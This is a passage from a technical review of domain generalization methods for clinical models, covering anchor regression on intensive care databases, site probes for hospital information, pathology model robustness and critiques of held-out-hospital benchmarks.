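But anchor regression can fail to penalize a shortcut whose strength varies between hospitals if the model's average error doesn't vary. This happens with the scanner marker in the earlier two-hospital example. The marker was equally common at both hospitals, and so was the disease. A model that predicted an 85% risk with the marker and 15% without it would have an average prediction of 50% at each hospital, which equals the disease rate. Both average residuals would be zero, so no value of γ would remove the marker.

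In theory, the linear method protects against poor predictions at new hospitals that differ in the same ways as the training hospitals do, but by more, and γ sets how much more. Londschien and colleagues also introduce anchor boosting, which applies the penalty to boosted trees. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the remaining errors, and can represent more complicated relationships than a linear model. The linear method's guarantee does not extend to anchor boosting.

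### Gains on nine intensive care databases

The nine databases contain about 400,000 patients from three continents. Londschien and colleagues treated six of them as core databases: the four that Rockenschaub and colleagues used, SICdb from Salzburg, and the older part of MIMIC-III. They held out each core database in turn and trained on the other five.

They trained on all six core databases and used the remaining three, which they expected to be the most dissimilar, only for evaluation. NWICU covers 12 hospitals around Chicago and has sparser records, PICdb comes from a Chinese children's hospital, and Zigong contains only patients with suspected infection at another Chinese hospital.

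The models predicted two blood measurements, creatinine (a sign of kidney function) and lactate (which is high in circulatory failure). They also predicted acute kidney injury and circulatory failure as yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows the approximate gains over the same model with γ = 1, which is ERM.

| Outcome and model | Improvement | Test databases |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, boosted trees | 1% lower squared error | eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III, NWICU |
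| Creatinine, boosted trees | 3% lower squared error | PICdb |
| Creatinine, linear model | 1–3% lower squared error | SICdb, Zigong, PICdb |
| Kidney injury, boosted trees | 1% higher AUPRC | Some databases |
| Kidney injury, boosted trees | 4% higher AUPRC | PICdb |

For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty again helped on some databases, often the three kept for evaluation. Londschien and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not uniformly positive and describe the models' performance at new hospitals as rather poor in absolute terms.

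To show the practical size of a 1% gain, the researchers trained models on increasingly large samples of local patients from the test database until these models matched the score of the model trained elsewhere. For anchor boosting on MIMIC-III, and for linear anchor regression on eICU, SICdb and Zigong, the best penalty roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the model trained elsewhere.

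Converting a gain in accuracy into an equivalent number of extra patients shows how much more data would be needed to achieve the same gain, but a large number doesn't mean a large benefit to patients. Once a model has trained on data from thousands of patients, more data reduces its error only slowly, so even a small gain can correspond to many extra patients.

The conversion also complicates the claim that the method helps most where hospitals are most dissimilar. For creatinine, PICdb is the most dissimilar database by this measure, since fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the external models. The method reduced squared error most on PICdb, but the gain there was relatively small when converted to equivalent patients.

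MIMIC-III is a doubtful example of a new hospital because its data come from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, which was among the training databases when MIMIC-III was held out. The two databases differ in years and record-keeping software, so the result may show that the penalty helps with those changes. Evidence about new institutions has to come from the other databases.

### Choosing the penalty without the new hospital's data

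The gains in the table come from curves that show the test score at many values of γ. A developer would have to choose γ without seeing those curves. Londschien and colleagues tried choosing it by holding out one training database at a time and keeping the value with the best average score. This typically selected a γ between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too low for the three dissimilar ones, where the penalty can help most.

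The core databases resemble one another more than they resemble a children's hospital, so a developer can't tell from holding one out how strong the penalty should be for such a hospital. The developer could instead choose the penalty strength, γ, that works best for the worst-scoring training database. However, some databases have noisier outcomes than others, so the one with the largest error may not be the one least like the rest.

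Expert judgement about the likely size of the difference is not enough to choose γ either. In the linear models for creatinine, when the ordinary regularization (a penalty on large coefficients) was ten times stronger, the best γ was about ten times smaller. The two penalties therefore seem to have partly the same effect, and the right value of one depends on the other.

The reported gains are therefore closer to DomainBed results with test-domain validation than to what a developer could expect. They show that a useful penalty exists, and that a badly chosen one can lose much of the gain.

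### Why this penalty may succeed where others fail

The type of model can't explain the gain by itself, because setting γ = 1 trains the same linear model or trees in the ordinary way. The type of model may still make the penalty easier to apply, since software can solve the linear problem exactly, whereas neural network training can stop at many different solutions. Fitting 1,000 boosted trees to a million observations also took only 30 to 60 seconds on a machine with 32 processor cores, so the researchers could test many values of γ.

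Trees don't transfer especially well in general either. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, moved models between a university hospital in Dresden and MIMIC-IV. Simple and moderately complex models, such as generalized additive models, transferred significantly better than highly complex ones, which included boosted trees. A generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, which limits the complexity of the local patterns it can learn.

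Anchor regression's milder penalty is a more likely explanation. The method is the same as ERM at γ = 1, and raising γ penalizes only systematic errors. In the comparison by Rockenschaub and colleagues, VREx penalized differences in the whole loss across databases, with a weight of at least 100. Some of those differences exist because the outcome is harder to predict in some databases, and a model can remove them only by becoming worse somewhere.

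Londschien and colleagues also used more varied training and test databases. They trained on five or six databases instead of three, and their test databases included children and patients selected for infection. PICdb's average log creatinine is −0.38, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 in the core databases. A penalty on average errors suits a hospital where the typical level of a measurement differs from that in the training hospitals.

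The choice of metric may explain part of the contrast. If a model overestimates every patient at a hospital by the same amount, correcting this lowers the squared error but leaves AUROC unchanged, so Rockenschaub and colleagues would not have seen such a gain. This can't be the whole explanation, because AUPRC, which also depends on how the model ranks patients, rose by about 4% for kidney injury in PICdb.

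For predicting lactate, Londschien and colleagues also replaced the database name as anchor with diagnosis codes, with details such as ward and year of admission, and with patient identity. Linear anchor regression could still improve the score on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb with each of these anchors, which makes it less clear that the method works by removing hospital-specific patterns. Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates violations of its assumptions, because staff usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, which violates them.

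It could also mean that the penalty improves the models more generally. When each patient is a separate group, the penalty puts more weight on errors that persist throughout a patient's stay and less on hourly fluctuations. That might help at a new hospital even if the original model never relied on a hospital shortcut.

Londschien and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training but did not run VREx, CORAL or GroupDRO on the same data, so it is unknown whether those methods would also have helped with a gentler penalty and more varied hospitals.

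### How many local patients external data can replace

Londschien and colleagues also measured how much external data is worth to a hospital that has some labelled patients of its own. They found three regimes:

- With very few local patients, the best choice is to use the external model unchanged, which is domain generalization.
- With more local patients, it is better to adjust the external model to them.
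- With many local patients, a model trained on them alone does best, and the external data adds nothing.

For linear models in the second regime, they minimize

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Xᵢβ)² + α ‖β − β_source‖²

over the local patients, where β_source contains the external model's coefficients. A large α keeps the new coefficients close to the old ones, while a small α gives the local data more influence. For boosted trees, they keep the existing splits and blend the old prediction at the end of each branch with a new local one. The hospital chooses the strength of the adjustment by cross-validation on its own patients.

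SICdb was the most dissimilar core database. For the other five, the external data was as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and outcome. The external data stopped being useful once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For creatinine or lactate in PICdb, data from all six core databases together was only as useful as data from about 100 local patients.

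A children's hospital in that position would gain much less from a better invariance penalty than from labelling a few hundred of its own cases. For an adult hospital with no labelled data, however, even a small improvement to the external model could replace data from many local patients.

Bohlen and colleagues similarly recommend external models only for hospitals with little or no local data. Simple local models did well with small datasets, and complex ones needed much larger datasets to outperform them.

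Another approach is to train a larger model on more hospitals, as Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) did in *A foundation model for intensive care unlocking generalization across tasks and domains at scale*. According to Londschien and colleagues, quadrupling the external data in that study helped about as much as doubling the local data. If this relationship continued to hold, matching a tenfold increase in local data would take about a hundred times as much external data.

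At new hospitals, the foundation model performed about as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients, which is similar to the results for anchor boosting. The two studies share several researchers and much of their data, so they do not independently confirm each other. Their agreement still suggests that neither a larger model nor an invariance penalty has removed the advantage of local data.

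### Survival data and later years

Two further studies tested domain generalization on health records without holding out hospitals. In *Evaluating Domain Generalization for Survival Analysis in Clinical Studies*, Pfisterer, Harbron and colleagues (2022) predicted how long cancer patients would live. They tested five changes of population, including from clinical trials to routine care, from one type of lung cancer to another, and from younger patients to older ones. They adapted IRM and three other domain generalization approaches to this task and compared them with standard survival models.

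Domain generalization algorithms did not consistently beat ordinary training, and the ordinarily trained models lost less accuracy than studies of medical images had reported. The models used only about five inputs, chosen because doctors already knew they were relevant, which left little room for shortcuts. In the test on older patients, the researchers measured no clear change in the patients' characteristics or in how those characteristics related to survival. Improvements from domain generalization tended to occur where populations differed more, which agrees with the anchor regression results.

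*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used MIMIC data from a single hospital and held out later years. According to Spathis and Hyland, the domain generalization methods struggled to beat ordinary training at predicting deaths, sepsis, long stays and invasive ventilation. Only the sepsis models showed a significant change over time. In the other three tasks, as in the southern region of eICU, the algorithms had little lost performance to recover.

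## Whether hospital information leaves the model's representation

Methods such as DANN and CORAL are designed to remove hospital information from a network's features. Researchers can check this by training a second classifier to predict the hospital from those features. So far, they have not found a reliable link between the amount of hospital information and accuracy at new hospitals. In one chest radiograph study, adversarial training removed some of the information without clearly improving the diagnosis. On Camelyon17, even ordinary training (ERM) made the hospitals harder to tell apart, with no sign that this helped.

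### How a site probe works

A site probe is a simple classifier that predicts the hospital from a model's representation. Researchers freeze the trained network, pass images from each hospital through it, fit a logistic regression that predicts the hospital from the resulting vectors, and measure its accuracy on other images. DANN already contains a hospital detector, but that detector trains alongside a network that is trained to make it fail, so it may fail only because it is weak or lags behind. A new probe fitted to the frozen features is a stricter test.

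Chance is the accuracy a probe could reach without using the features. It is 50% for two hospitals with equal numbers of images, 33% for three, and higher when the numbers are unequal. In Zhang and colleagues' radiograph training data, a probe that always predicted "MIMIC-CXR" would be right 57% of the time.

A probe that clearly beats chance on new images proves that the features carry information about the hospital, but that information can also be present when the probe performs at chance. If two equally common hospitals have the same average representation, a logistic regression probe does best by giving every image a 50% probability of coming from each hospital, even if the hospitals differ in other ways. Suppose two features each equal +1 or −1 equally often, and they always match at Hospital A and never match at Hospital B. Both features average zero at both hospitals, so the probe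 stays at chance, but the product of the features identifies the hospital every time. A penalty that equalized only the averages could therefore reduce the probe to chance without removing the information.

A small neural network could find this pattern, though it too might miss others. A linear probe tests only whether a linear disease classifier could easily pick up the hospital from the same features. If a developer later adds a more flexible classifier, it could use hospital information that the probe missed.

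Hospital information also differs from a shortcut. A site probe would miss the scanner marker in the earlier two-hospital example, just as DANN's discriminator would. In the Mount Sinai and NIH example, the valid finding would let a probe reach 58% only because pneumonia is more common at Mount Sinai. Fitting separate probes for diseased and healthy patients would remove this false alarm and detect the marker, but only weakly.

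### Adversarial training on chest radiographs

Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, measured both hospital information and diagnostic performance. They pretrained a small network on NIH and CheXpert radiographs without disease labels, training it to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image. A second version added a hospital detector with gradient reversal, as in DANN.

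They then froze each network and trained a linear pneumonia classifier on NIH labels. The main test set came from a pneumonia detection competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The site probe used 7,000 images each from NIH and CheXpert. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Measure | Without hospital detector | With hospital detector |
|---|---|---|
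| Site probe accuracy (chance 0.50) | 0.989 ± 0.002 | 0.850 ± 0.005 |
| Pneumonia AUROC, RSNA | 0.780 ± 0.020 | 0.724 ± 0.096 |
| Pneumonia AUROC, CheXpert | 0.731 ± 0.055 | 0.800 ± 0.040 |

Adversarial training raised the probe's error rate from about 1% to 15%, but much of the information about the hospital remained. An accuracy of 85% implies that the features still carry at least 0.39 of the one bit needed to distinguish two equally common hospitals. Bouaziz and Chebouba claim only that they reduced the leakage. They acknowledge that a linear probe is an incomplete measure, so more information may remain than it detects.

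The effect on diagnosis is unclear. The drop of 0.056 on RSNA is about as large as its standard error, so three runs can't establish that the hospital detector did harm. The increase in spread is more suggestive, but a difference this large would occur about 8% of the time if both versions were equally variable and their scores followed a bell curve. The average rose on CheXpert, but that test set has only eight pneumonia cases, and the pretraining had already used other CheXpert images.

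The researchers chose the strength of the adversarial term in a quick search on one run. Their criterion combined site leakage with AUROC on validation data from the target side, so a developer with no data from the new hospital could not use it.

### Why the RSNA images are not from a new hospital

All 30,000 images in the RSNA dataset come from the NIH collection, according to the paper that introduced the dataset, *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The 18 radiologists who labelled the images came from 16 institutions. Bouaziz and Chebouba describe RSNA as a held-out hospital with images from multiple institutions, but the RSNA test used the same hospital that supplied the classifier's training data, so it does not measure performance at a new hospital.

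Some images may appear in both training and testing. The classifier's training set contained 26,454 of about 112,000 NIH images. If the researchers drew these at random, about 24% of the RSNA images would also be in the training set, and they report no check for duplicates. They also list 30,227 RSNA cases, which is more than the number of images in the dataset, possibly because they counted an image once for each opacity a radiologist marked.

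The two datasets differ mainly in how their images were selected and labeled. The RSNA radiologists assigned labels from the images instead of from written reports, and Shih and colleagues chose half the images because their original labels suggested pneumonia or something similar. This may be why the network without the hospital detector scored higher on RSNA than on its own NIH validation set, where its AUROC was 0.622. However, that validation set had only 27 pneumonia cases.

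The same problem affects the leave-one-site-out results. Bouaziz and Chebouba held out NIH, CheXpert and RSNA in turn and report that pretraining on the other two improved AUROC by about 0.095. But the NIH and RSNA images come from the same hospital, so holding out either one leaves that hospital in the training data. Only holding out CheXpert tests a new hospital, and they don't give that result separately. In that case, the hospital detector would be learning to distinguish two sets of images from the same hospital. The 0.095 gain also comes from the pretraining, so it isn't evidence for removing hospital information. For adversarial training, they report only that it can help under some shifts.

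The probe results compare NIH with CheXpert, so they don't depend on RSNA. They are still good evidence that adversarial training can reduce hospital information without eliminating it.

### Invariance at the training hospitals only

A method can also succeed at the hospitals it trains on and fail at a new one. *Failure to Achieve Domain Invariance With Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Korevaar, Tennakoon and Bab-Hadiashar, 2023) studied this kind of problem in medical images and reached the conclusion in its title. A later paper, *Domain Generalization by Learning from Privileged Medical Imaging Information* (Korevaar, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2023), cites that study as evidence that the algorithms do not beat ERM when researchers select models fairly.

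The later paper reports a small comparison on retinal scans from three scanner manufacturers, with each manufacturer held out in turn. Average accuracy was 0.911 for ERM, 0.907 for MMD, 0.896 for IRM and 0.880 for DANN. A network that also learned to predict the severity of the fluid in the retina reached 0.934. This extra task adds medical information rather than removing hospital information. However, the domains were scanner types, not hospitals, and the comparison did not measure how much scanner information each network kept.

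Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, looked for the point at which a network fails. They calculated four error rates for each trained network:

1. The network's error at the training hospitals.
2. The lowest error that any linear classifier could reach at the new hospital, using the network's features and the new hospital's labels.
3. The error at the new hospital of the one linear classifier that works best for the training and new hospitals together.
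4. The network's actual error at the new hospital.

Suppose these rates are 5%, 12%, 15% and 29%. Of the final 29% error, 5 points were already present at the training hospitals. Another 7 were added because the features separate sick from healthy patients less well at the new hospital, and 3 because the hospitals need different classifiers. The last 14 were added because training did not find the classifier that would have worked for all of them. An invariance method that improves the classifier can reduce only these last 14 points.

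The researchers also used linear classifiers to measure how easily the features revealed the domain, first among the training domains and then with the unseen ones included. They prove that a network makes no errors in the unseen domains if it makes none in training and its features have the same distribution within each label in every domain. A training method can't enforce matching distributions in the unseen domains, because it has no data from them.

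On a version of Colored MNIST, all the algorithms made the training domains indistinguishable, but most left the unseen domains easy to recognize and had error rates above 0.8 on them. One method penalized statistical dependence between the features and the domain. With a strong enough penalty, its features became invariant across all the domains, and its error in the unseen domains fell to 0.09, the same as in training. Removing domain information can therefore work as intended if the invariance extends to the new domain.

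### Camelyon17 and the features of an unseen hospital

The results differed on Camelyon17, where Galstyan and colleagues trained on three hospitals and kept one for validation and one for testing. Adding the validation hospital hardly changed how easily a classifier could tell the hospitals apart, so the invariance learned in training carried over. But this invariance was not correlated with the error at the validation hospital. In the better networks, the largest part of that error came from features that did not separate tumor from normal tissue well enough.

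Early in training, the features still revealed the hospital, and their ability to separate tumor from normal tissue at the unseen hospitals was fairly stable. After the first few passes through the data, many methods, including ERM, made the hospitals harder to distinguish, and this ability then began to vary widely between training stages and between runs. The researchers describe this as invariance degrading the representation, but say the causal link is unclear. Both changes could result from the network fitting its training hospitals more and more closely.

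One experiment tested whether freezing the features of a network pretrained on unlabeled photographs, and training only a linear classifier on top, would keep hospital information out of the representation. The frozen features still distinguished the hospitals well. The table gives the error rates.

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network trained from random weights | 0.164 | 0.287 |
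| ERM, frozen features | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| ERM, frozen features, no weight decay | 0.097 | 0.070 |
| GroupDRO, frozen features | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| IRM, frozen features | 0.147 | 0.081 |

Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, ordinary training (ERM) on frozen features cut the error at the test hospital by about three quarters. IRM and GroupDRO did slightly worse on the same features. Good performance at an unseen hospital therefore doesn't require features that conceal which hospital the data came from.

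The comparison does not show that keeping the hospital information caused the improvement, because the frozen network also had a different architecture and was pretrained on a large collection of photographs, whereas the other started from random weights. A better control would start from the same pretrained network and retrain all of it. Freezing is not necessary for low error, since ERM did well on the same dataset in the comparison by Zamanitajeddin and colleagues. The improvement was also much smaller at the validation hospital, where error fell from 0.164 to 0.138 with the usual weight decay.

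### Demographic information and fairness elsewhere

The best evidence for removing information comes from work on patients' age, race and sex. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with six methods, including ERM, GroupDRO and DANN. They used DANN to try to remove information about the patient's demographic group instead of the hospital. They then froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to predict the demographic group from its features, just as a site probe predicts the hospital.

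Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients that a model missed. Networks whose features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the reported examples. This fits the idea that the networks used demographic shortcuts, but the researchers point out that a model can encode a patient's group without using it.

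At the training hospital, ERM's gap for an enlarged heart between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was about 20 percentage points, and GroupDRO and DANN could close it with little loss of AUROC. But a small gap in MIMIC-CXR did not reliably predict a small gap at other hospitals. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the correlation between fairness in MIMIC-CXR and fairness elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three.

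A network can also become unfair at a new hospital. One ERM network, trained on CheXpert to recognize radiographs without disease, wrongly labeled sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

The researchers then compared ways of choosing a network using only data from the training hospital. They considered networks with an AUROC close to that of the best ERM network and averaged the results over 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller gaps on the outside datasets than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Of the six methods, DANN had the smallest average gap there.

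The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, make this evidence look stronger than it is, probably because the test counted 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results as independent observations. Two of the five outside datasets also come from Bethesda, where the NIH hospital is.

The finding still matters because it links less information in the features to better behavior at other hospitals. But the benefit was in fairness, and a model can narrow the gap between groups by becoming less accurate for the group it served better. The methods also used each patient's age, race or sex during training, which identified the possible shortcut to remove. Removing hospital information means removing the combined effects of scanners, patients and labelling rules, which is more likely to discard something useful.

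### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Hospital information is also easy to find in pathology foundation models. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues tested 20 of these models with PathoROB, a benchmark they introduced. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the researchers could identify a slide's hospital from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy.

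This information can affect a diagnosis. BIFOLD describes a classifier that called clearly malignant tissue normal because it had learned to associate the hospital it came from with healthy tissue. An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), found more generally that when classifiers mistook one cancer type for another, the errors could be traced to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than probe accuracy alone because it connects the hospital information to particular wrong predictions.

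PathoROB's main metric is the robustness index, which measures whether images close together in the feature space share their biology more than their hospital (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher.

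*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised every model's index, by 0.048 to 0.366, and that scores converged toward about 0.9. The models lost little of their ability to group tissue of the same class. A linear probe may still identify the hospital when the index is high, because it can use a feature that differs slightly but consistently between hospitals, even if the difference is too small to change which images are neighbors.

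Correcting the features after training gives less consistent results. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts features for differences between centers, on whole-slide classifiers. With the CONCH foundation model and one type of slide classifier, ComBat raised the robustness score by 7.84 points on Camelyon16, a lymph node dataset, but lowered it by 4.42 points on a breast cancer dataset. The average gain over four datasets was 0.33 points. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues found that combining stain normalization with feature correction did not eliminate the drops in performance between hospitals.

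### Why information and transfer can come apart

Hospital information in a model's representation and the model's performance at a new hospital can change independently. Suppose a linear model's representation has two features, a medical finding and a number that identifies the hospital, and the disease classifier gives the hospital number a weight of zero. A site probe would identify the hospital perfectly. Deleting the hospital number would reduce the probe's accuracy to chance but would not change any diagnosis.

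A model's features can therefore carry less information about the hospital without the model transferring any better. The chest radiograph experiment is consistent with this, but it did not include a test at a new hospital. Camelyon17 provides better evidence, because the features of several methods became less informative about the hospital but error at the unseen hospital did not fall. A penalty meant to remove hospital information may also remove medical evidence, which makes transfer worse.

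Transfer can also improve while hospital information stays in the representation. The frozen features on Camelyon17 are the clearest case, whatever the reason for their advantage. Bouaziz and Chebouba found something similar when they replaced a network pretrained on photographs with one pretrained on radiographs. AUROC on RSNA rose from 0.674 to 0.780, while the site probe was still 98.9% accurate. However, that gain was on images from the training hospital.

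When disease rates differ between the training hospitals, ERM rarely gives the hospital number a weight of exactly zero, and the errors in pathology show that classifiers use such information. A site probe can show that this shortcut is available, but testing whether a model uses it requires changing the hospital signal, or its link with the disease, and checking whether the predictions change.

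## What a held-out hospital score shows about shortcut removal

A score at a held-out hospital measures how well a model works there. It doesn't show whether training removed a shortcut, although researchers often cite a good score as evidence that it did. A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because its training removed a shortcut, or gain accuracy while relying on the shortcut as much as before. The result depends on how strongly the shortcut still predicts the label at that hospital, which the score doesn't measure.

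### Encoding, dependence and transfer

"We removed the shortcut" can mean that the model's representation no longer encodes the shortcut, that its predictions no longer depend on it, or that the model works at a new hospital. A held-out hospital score shows only whether the model works at that hospital. A probe on the frozen features, like the site probes in the previous section, gives evidence about encoding. To test dependence, researchers have to change the shortcut, or its link with the disease, and check whether the predictions or errors change.

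Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give an example where a network's encoding of a shortcut does not match its dependence on it. Doctors insert a chest drain, a tube, to treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so drains appear in many radiographs of patients with the condition but are not a sign of it. Kina and Petersen selected CheXpert training images so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, and trained a network with ERM. Its AUROC was 0.995 for distinguishing pneumothorax patients with a drain from patients who had neither pneumothorax nor a drain. In the misaligned comparison, between pneumothorax patients without a drain and patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, its AUROC was 0.226.

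They then left the network unchanged and adjusted its output scores, separately for patients with and without a drain, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. If 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a pneumothorax, the adjustment divides the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for the others. A score of 60% for a patient with a drain drops to 33%, and a score of 40% for a patient without one rises to 67%. The actual procedure fits the adjustment to validation patients.

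After this step, the AUROC was 0.73 for both comparisons. The features encoded the drain exactly as before, but the final score no longer favored patients who had one. The adjustment also did better than all the existing methods tested, including adversarial and distribution-matching methods that change the representation.

The network that scored 0.226 was still using some medical evidence, because a network that used only the drain would have scored 0. Kina and Petersen nevertheless take the score as a sign that the network had "fully learned" the shortcut. The adjustment is also limited, since it requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. If it preserves the order of patients within each group, as calibration normally does, it can't make the model better at finding a pneumothorax among patients without drains.

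The test set was also small. If the 100 test images divide evenly, each AUROC compares 25 images with 25 others, and the 95% interval around 0.73 is roughly 0.59 to 0.87. The experiment included no outside hospital, so it provides no evidence about transfer.

### The scanner marker at four new hospitals

In the earlier example, a scanner marker agreed with the label in 90% of cases at Hospital A and 80% at Hospital B, while a medical finding agreed with it in 75% of cases at both. ERM relied on the marker. The table shows how that model would perform at four new hospitals, alongside a corrected model that uses only the finding and an oracle model trained at the new hospital.

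| Marker agrees with label | Marker model | Corrected model | Change from removing the marker | Oracle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% | −15 points | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | +25 points | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | +65 points | 90% |

The correction removes the marker completely in every row. Yet a developer who tested only at the first hospital would conclude that it did harm, and one who tested only at the second would conclude that it did nothing. A tie with ERM therefore doesn't show whether the marker was removed, because a penalty too weak to remove it would also produce a tie.

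The corrected model has no shortcut left, but it scores 15 points below the oracle at the fourth hospital. The oracle scores higher because it learns the marker's reversed association with the label there.

A gain in accuracy is also ambiguous. Suppose a correction only halves the model's reliance on the marker, so that it follows the marker for half its patients and the finding for the rest. At the fourth hospital, its accuracy would be 42.5%, which is 32.5 points better than the marker model's, but it would still be wrong for most patients. A gain can also come from a part of the training unrelated to the shortcut.

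eX2L, a method from Medina and colleagues, illustrates this problem. It trains one classifier for the label and another for a named confounder, such as the background of a photograph, and penalizes the first for using the same image regions as the second. On the harder set of dog pictures, eX2L scored 82.2%, compared with 77.4% for ERM. But eX2L, unlike ERM, used balanced samples of the training images. The researchers found this sampling critical to their method, so the penalty may account for only part of the improvement.

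The results from the four hospitals are clearer if the researchers split the patients by whether the marker points to the correct label. The marker model classifies every patient in the first group correctly and every patient in the second group incorrectly. If the finding's errors are unrelated to the marker, the corrected model classifies 75% of each group correctly. This contrast appears at all four hospitals, including the one where the two models tie overall.

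### Outside data that shares the shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detectors lost half their performance on Spanish data, which exposed some of their shortcuts. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the original dataset, although the Spanish positive and negative images came from one region and one research team. Using simpler models did not reduce the drop in performance.

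In one pair of images, the left–right marker swap described earlier multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive image's by about 280. The shoulders tend to be higher in positive images, and when the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, its odds rose about 700-fold. For each edit, at most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

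The positioning shortcut also worked in the outside data, so that test resembles the first row of the table. Removing only this shortcut would probably have lowered the outside score.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that half the performance disappeared on outside data and that positioning explains part of the remaining half. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much positioning explains, and differences in image quality may explain some of the loss on outside data.

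DeGrave and colleagues' original dataset also shows a limit to removing information from a representation. Its positive and negative images came from separate sources, so the source and the diagnosis were effectively the same label. A network whose features carried no information about the source could not have detected COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues make this point about domain adaptation, and it also applies to DANN or CORAL if the two sources serve as domains.

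### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy away

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most leading benchmarks can't test robustness to shortcuts. They point to a pattern called accuracy on the line: across many models, those that score higher on new data from the training domains also score higher on the held-out domain. If the models relied on a shortcut that fails in the held-out domain, those that used it more should instead score higher on the training domains and lower on the held-out one.

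The marker example shows the reasoning. Suppose a model follows the marker for a share w of its patients and the finding for the rest, and the marker agrees with the label in a% of cases at the new hospital. The model's accuracy, in percent, is then

home: 75 + 10w

away: 75 + (a − 75)w.

As w increases, accuracy rises at home, while accuracy away rises if a is above 75 and falls if a is below 75. In this simple case, higher home accuracy goes with higher away accuracy only at hospitals where removing the marker would lower accuracy. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a useful benchmark must meet a similar condition, with the shortcut's link to the label reversed or much weaker in the held-out domain.

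If this argument is right, ERM's strong results on these benchmarks are weak evidence of which methods remove shortcuts. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the researchers advise preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line and being wary of averages over several datasets. They also advise against selecting models on data unlike that of the intended use.

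The argument is weaker when the models also differ in general quality. For example, the marker might agree with the label in 50% of cases at a new hospital. A network that ignores the marker but recognizes the finding poorly might score 60% everywhere. A better network that follows the marker for half its patients would score 80% at home and 62.5% at the new hospital. It leads in both places, although following the marker lowers its score at the new hospital by 12.5 points. Accuracy on the line can therefore appear even where a shortcut does harm.

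Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden harm in chest radiographs. They trained 1,800 networks on CheXpert, ChestX-ray8, PadChest and VinDr-CXR to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and they held out MIMIC-CXR. Across the networks, accuracy on images from the training hospitals and accuracy on MIMIC-CXR had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for MIMIC-CXR images on which this relation reversed, and found a subset of 55,000 (77%) with a correlation of −0.60.

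They calculated that correlation on networks that had not been used to choose the images, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The selected patients also differed significantly from the full set in sex, race and the presence of support devices such as chest drains.

The harm may still be modest, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. For the full set to have a correlation of 0.86, accuracy must vary between networks several times as much on the remaining 23% of images as on the selected 77%.

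The negative correlation could also have causes other than shortcuts. If MIMIC-CXR labels some appearance as normal and the training hospitals label it as abnormal, a network that learns the training rule better will make more errors on those images. The researchers showed that simply picking the most misclassified images gives a correlation near zero, which argues against random label errors but not against a consistent difference in labelling. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative.

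A hospital that buys a model could reasonably reject this criticism of benchmarks, because it wants correct predictions for its patients and a held-out score estimates how often it will get them. If the scanner marker is still predictive there, the hospital is better off without a correction that lowers the score by 15 points. Salaudeen and colleagues mention a related view, that a correlation which holds in aggregate is not spurious, but they respond that averages can hide harm to particular groups of patients.

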